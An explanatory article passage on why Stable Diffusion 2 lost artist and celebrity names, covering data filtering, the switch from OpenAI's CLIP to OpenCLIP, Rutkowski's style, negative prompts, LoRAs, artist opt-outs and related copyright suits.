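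Filtering out images of children also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and at producing young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. Stability AI's filter had a similar side effect when it misclassified ordinary pictures of people as pornography.

Creţu and colleagues trained on far fewer pictures than Stability AI did, and they did not test the removal of sexual images, partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define than "child". I still expect their fine-tuning result to carry over. Kamachee and colleagues, who favour filtering, accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to produce NSFW content.

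Filtering has held up better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. A plausible explanation for the difference is that expertise in biology consists of many facts that a model can't work out from the remaining text. A child looks a lot like an adult, so an image model that can draw adults already has most of what it needs to draw children.

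*Video Deepfake Abuse* cites *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering makes misuse harder, but two researchers worked on both papers. For Stable Diffusion, I would give more weight to Creţu and colleagues, because they tested image models with the same architecture as version 1.

### The disappearance of version 2

Between September 2025 and March 2026, Stability AI's own copies of the 2.x models disappeared from Hugging Face. The pages for version 2.0, both sizes of version 2.1 and the 2.0 inpainting model returned a "not found" error. Stability AI does not appear to have given a reason, and outsiders can't tell whether the models were deleted or only made private. Stanford's researchers had reported the CSAM in LAION-5B almost two years earlier, which makes it a less likely explanation. Other users had uploaded copies to the same site, so people could still download the filtered models.

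## The new text encoder and the loss of artist and celebrity names

Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working in version 2.0 prompts, though the adult-content filter was unlikely to remove the fantasy landscapes, wizards and dragons he is known for. Mostaque blamed the new text encoder. The news site Decrypt wrote in 2023 that Stability AI had removed Rutkowski's work from the training data, and researchers later repeated the claim. The evidence favours Mostaque's explanation for Rutkowski but isn't conclusive. For celebrities, the filter was probably part of the cause.

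### How CLIP learns a name

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks together on 400 million captioned images from the web. At each step they took 32,768 image-caption pairs and compared every image with every caption. Training pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. For a batch of $N$ pairs, it minimised

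$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/T}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/T}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose a batch holds only two pairs, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of 81%.

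In a caption such as "dragon by Greg Rutkowski", the word "dragon" already rules out nearly every other image in the batch. The name only helps distinguish the image from the few other dragons, so the encoder needs many examples to learn which images match the name. A name in 20,000 of the 400 million captions appears once or twice per batch on average, while a name in 100 captions appears about once in 122 batches.

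### From a name to a picture

The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. "Rutkowski" might become "rut" and "kowski". Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers, and the encoder's layers then mix in information from the tokens before it. If the encoder has learned the name, the numbers for the name's last fragment reflect how Rutkowski's paintings look. Otherwise, they reflect little more than the fact that a Polish surname follows the words "in the style of".

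The U-Net takes in these numbers through cross-attention. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(n)) + g\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(p)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(n))\right]$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $n$ is the empty text, and $g$ is the strength of the exaggeration, often about 7.5. The name can change the picture only by changing $\tau(p)$. If "a castle in the style of Greg Rutkowski" and "a castle in the style of Greg Kowalski" give almost the same numbers, the user gets almost the same castle. This holds even if the U-Net trained on hundreds of Rutkowski's paintings, because it learned to associate those paintings with numbers that many other names also produce.

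An image model can still learn a name that was rare in its text encoder's training data, but learning it is harder. The encoder never produces exactly the same numbers for two different spellings, and the U-Net can learn to use a small difference if it trains on enough examples. Fine-tuning can even teach a model a made-up word while the encoder stays fixed. The difficulty is greatest for artists with few captioned pictures.

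### Comparing the two encoders

Version 1 used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and version 2 used the text half of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Beaumont (2022), in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, announced the new encoder and compared it with OpenAI's:

| | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 400 million, unpublished | about 2 billion, public |
| Passes through the data | 32 | 16 |
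| Parameters in the text encoder | 124 million | 354 million |
| Right label for an ImageNet picture | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Right COCO picture in the top five for a caption | 61% | 73.4% |
| Right Flickr picture in the top five for a caption | 87% | 94% |

The new encoder did better on all three tests, which gives some support to Stability AI's claim of better quality. But the tests cover everyday objects and scenes, so an encoder could do well on all of them without recognising any living illustrator's name.

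According to The Decoder, Mostaque wrote, "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." OpenAI never published its data, so he can't have counted them, but its collection method supports his claim about celebrities. Radford and colleagues looked for captions containing any of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. The terms included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, which must have covered most film stars but were much less certain to include an illustrator of fantasy games.

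LAION gathered its image-caption pairs from a general crawl of the web and used one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models to discard poor matches. The dataset certainly included artists, since Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, easily found 70 living digital artists with more than 100 images each. Mostaque's "does not" is therefore too strong, but an artist's name could still have had less influence in LAION's training than in OpenAI's. If both datasets had the same 100 pictures of an artist's work, OpenAI's encoder would have trained on them 3,200 times in total and LAION's 1,600 times, among far more pictures of other things.

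Accounts differ on whether LAION also removed sexual images from the encoder's training data. O'Connor (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, wrote that OpenCLIP had trained on an aesthetic subset of LAION-5B without NSFW images. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14* lists the two-billion-pair English subset as the training data and calls the dataset "uncurated". It mentions that people can extract a safer subset but doesn't say that LAION trained on one. Beaumont's figures also make heavy filtering unlikely, since 32 billion samples over 16 passes is 2 billion pairs per pass, close to the whole English subset. O'Connor's description fits the data Stability AI used for the U-Net, so he probably confused the two.

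### Rutkowski and his popularity

Rutkowski has illustrated *Dungeons & Dragons*, *Magic: The Gathering* and several video games. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) reports that his name appeared in 93,000 prompts on Lexica, while Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo each appeared in 2,000 or fewer. Hyperallergic reported a much smaller, tenfold gap from the same site. Lexica tracked more than 10 million images and prompts, so Rutkowski's name appeared in up to 0.9% of them.

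Part of this was luck. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had included his name in an example prompt. He had also given his online pictures English descriptions, which help blind people who use screen readers, and these provided web scrapers with ready-made captions.

At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience, but he changed his mind when imitations turned up in searches for his name. He didn't blame the people who put his name in prompts, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but he had begun to see the practice as a threat to artists' careers.

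### Whether Stability AI removed his work

*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) seems at first to confirm Decrypt's account. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained a network to give similar embeddings to pictures in the same style, using 511,921 LAION images whose captions named artists, media or movements. For each of 96 artists, they averaged the embeddings of real paintings, then prompted version 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" that artist and measured how similar the results' embeddings were to the average. After looking through the pictures, they proposed that a similarity score below 0.5 indicates the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present.

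Rutkowski and Ruan Jia, another fantasy illustrator, both scored low in version 2.1, although version 1.4 had captured their styles. The measure is imperfect. When the researchers tested it on paintings by 1,119 artists, the closest match was by the right artist 64.6% of the time. But it did better than untrained people on a similar task, and Rutkowski's low score agrees with users' observation that his style had gone.

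The scores can't show why, because between 1.4 and 2.1 Stability AI both changed the encoder and trained a new U-Net on differently filtered data. An artist would score low if the encoder barely recognised the name or if the paintings were missing from the training data. Somepalli and colleagues came across Decrypt's article after finishing the study and cited it for the claim that Rutkowski's work was excluded, so their paper is not independent evidence for that claim. They then suggested that Stability AI had removed five other artists with low scores, or made the model unlearn them.

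Some of their other results suggest that Stability AI did not remove modern artists in general. Leonid Afremov, who died in 2019 and whose paintings are still in copyright, scored high in version 2.1. Carne Griffiths, a contemporary British artist, scored higher than Lichtenstein, Klimt and Picasso. If the company had been removing recent artists to avoid lawsuits, it probably would have removed these two. It could still have removed Rutkowski alone, but the published description of the training data mentions filters for nudity, size and attractiveness and none for artists.

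For version 2.1, Stability AI loosened the adult-content filter but kept the encoder. If the strict filter had removed Rutkowski's paintings by mistake, some of his style should have come back in 2.1. O'Connor ran the same prompt through versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1, and 1.5 was still clearly the best at reproducing his style. This makes the encoder the more likely cause, although the further training on the looser data was short and O'Connor compared only a few pictures.

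Textual inversion could provide a better test. This technique leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new "word", a list of numbers that makes the model reproduce the look of a few reference pictures. If such a word convincingly imitated Rutkowski's style in version 2.0, that would mean the U-Net could already produce it and the problem was how the encoder handled his name. The U-Net might still have learned the style from similar painters, so someone would also have to check the training data for his paintings.

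### Celebrities

O'Connor found that version 2.0 drew Keanu Reeves about as well as 1.5 when the prompt was just his name, so the new encoder had clearly learned at least one film star. Version 2.0 did much worse when a prompt put a celebrity into a more complicated scene. One picture that should have shown Robert Downey Jr. looked more like Steve Carell.

Version 2.1, which used the same encoder but a looser filter, drew a recognisable Downey from the same prompt and settings. Mostaque's explanation therefore seems incomplete for celebrities. But the test covered very few names, and the extra training may also have helped.

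### Negative prompts, LoRAs and SDXL

Users who had relied on Rutkowski's name to improve their pictures turned to negative prompts. A negative prompt replaces the empty text $n$ in the formula above, so each step moves the picture away from whatever the user lists. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* (Willison, 2022) gives the example of asking for a cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dalí while excluding "trees, green".

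Mostaque used a long list of faults, including "poorly drawn hands", "extra limbs" and "blurry". O'Connor tried the list on pictures of an infinity pool. It drastically improved the pictures from version 2.0, though those from 1.5 were still better overall. With a longer description of the pool, the list improved every picture from 2.0, but those from 1.5 matched the description less well. He used only three random starting points for each test, so the results illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

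A negative prompt can improve a picture in general, but it can't bring back a particular painter. For that, users made a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches a model a style. The maker keeps each of the model's large grids of numbers, $W$, fixed and trains two thin ones, $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With an inner width of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 16,000. A LoRA therefore takes little compute to train and is easy to share. According to the 2023 Decrypt article, users had made one that imitated Rutkowski against his wishes, so he had only a short break from imitation, whatever the reason his name had stopped working.

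SDXL, released in July 2023, brought OpenAI's encoder back. According to its technical report, it joins the output of OpenAI's ViT-L to that of a larger OpenCLIP model, so the U-Net gets 768 numbers from the first and 1,280 from the second for each token. This weakens the theory that Stability AI had dropped OpenAI's encoder to get rid of artists' names, because by July 2023 artists were already suing the company and it had more reason to avoid their names than in November 2022.

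### The suspected legal motive

O'Connor thought the switch might protect the developers from lawsuits. Users suspected that this was the motive, but Mostaque did not confirm it. There is better evidence of a technical motive. On 15 September 2022, Beaumont wrote that a better CLIP model could improve Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had paid for the computing used to train the new encoder, so it had an obvious interest in using it. Mostaque also told users that public data would give the company more control and transparency. This evidence does not exclude a legal motive, and Stability AI may have welcomed the loss of names without having planned it.

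### The promise of an opt-out

In September 2022 artists had no working way to remove their pictures from the training data. The manager of the painter Steve Henderson had asked Stability AI to remove his work and got no reply. The company's chief technology officer told artists to contact LAION instead. After the November release, Mostaque said the move to LAION's data could let the company offer artists an opt-out in future.

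In December 2022, Stability AI said it would respect opt-outs when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Artists could register them through Have I Been Trained, a search site founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. By March 2023, the organisation behind the site had counted more than 80 million opted-out images. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024 without publishing a list of its training images, so artists can't check whether it kept the promise. The opt-out also didn't affect versions 1 and 2, which people could still download, or LoRAs.

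### Style and copyright

Copyright generally protects particular works, not an artist's style. Another illustrator may paint glowing castles in Rutkowski's style but may not copy the composition and details of one of his paintings. The line isn't always clear. In 1987 a New York court found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, and it counted style as part of what the poster had copied.

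So the loss of Rutkowski's name answers only part of the artists' complaint. They also object that developers copied their pictures to train the models. If Mostaque was right, Stability AI still did that for version 2.0. Casper and colleagues argue that courts should also consider how well a model can imitate an artist. They prompted version 1.5 to imitate each of 70 artists, and CLIP matched 81% of the results to the right name. With random names in place of the artists', it matched 8.6%. Their proposal would put a model that can't imitate Rutkowski in a better legal position than version 1.5, though the model might gain nothing under a rule that considers only training.

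Stability AI has used the distinction between copying a style and copying a work in its defence. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that the three companies asked a court in October 2026 to dismiss claims over about 104,000 car photographs. They argued that training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look".

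British courts have not ruled on whether the training was lawful. The photo agency Getty Images dropped that claim late in its trial against Stability AI, partly because of jurisdiction, according to the law firm CMS. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith then found that the model did not store the photographs and so was not an infringing copy. Getty appealed the copyright decision and, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, refiled its American suit in California.

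Rutkowski is a plaintiff in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which three artists, including Karla Ortiz, filed in California in January 2023. He joined when they amended their complaint that November. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. On 29 September 2027, the judge will hear arguments about whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.
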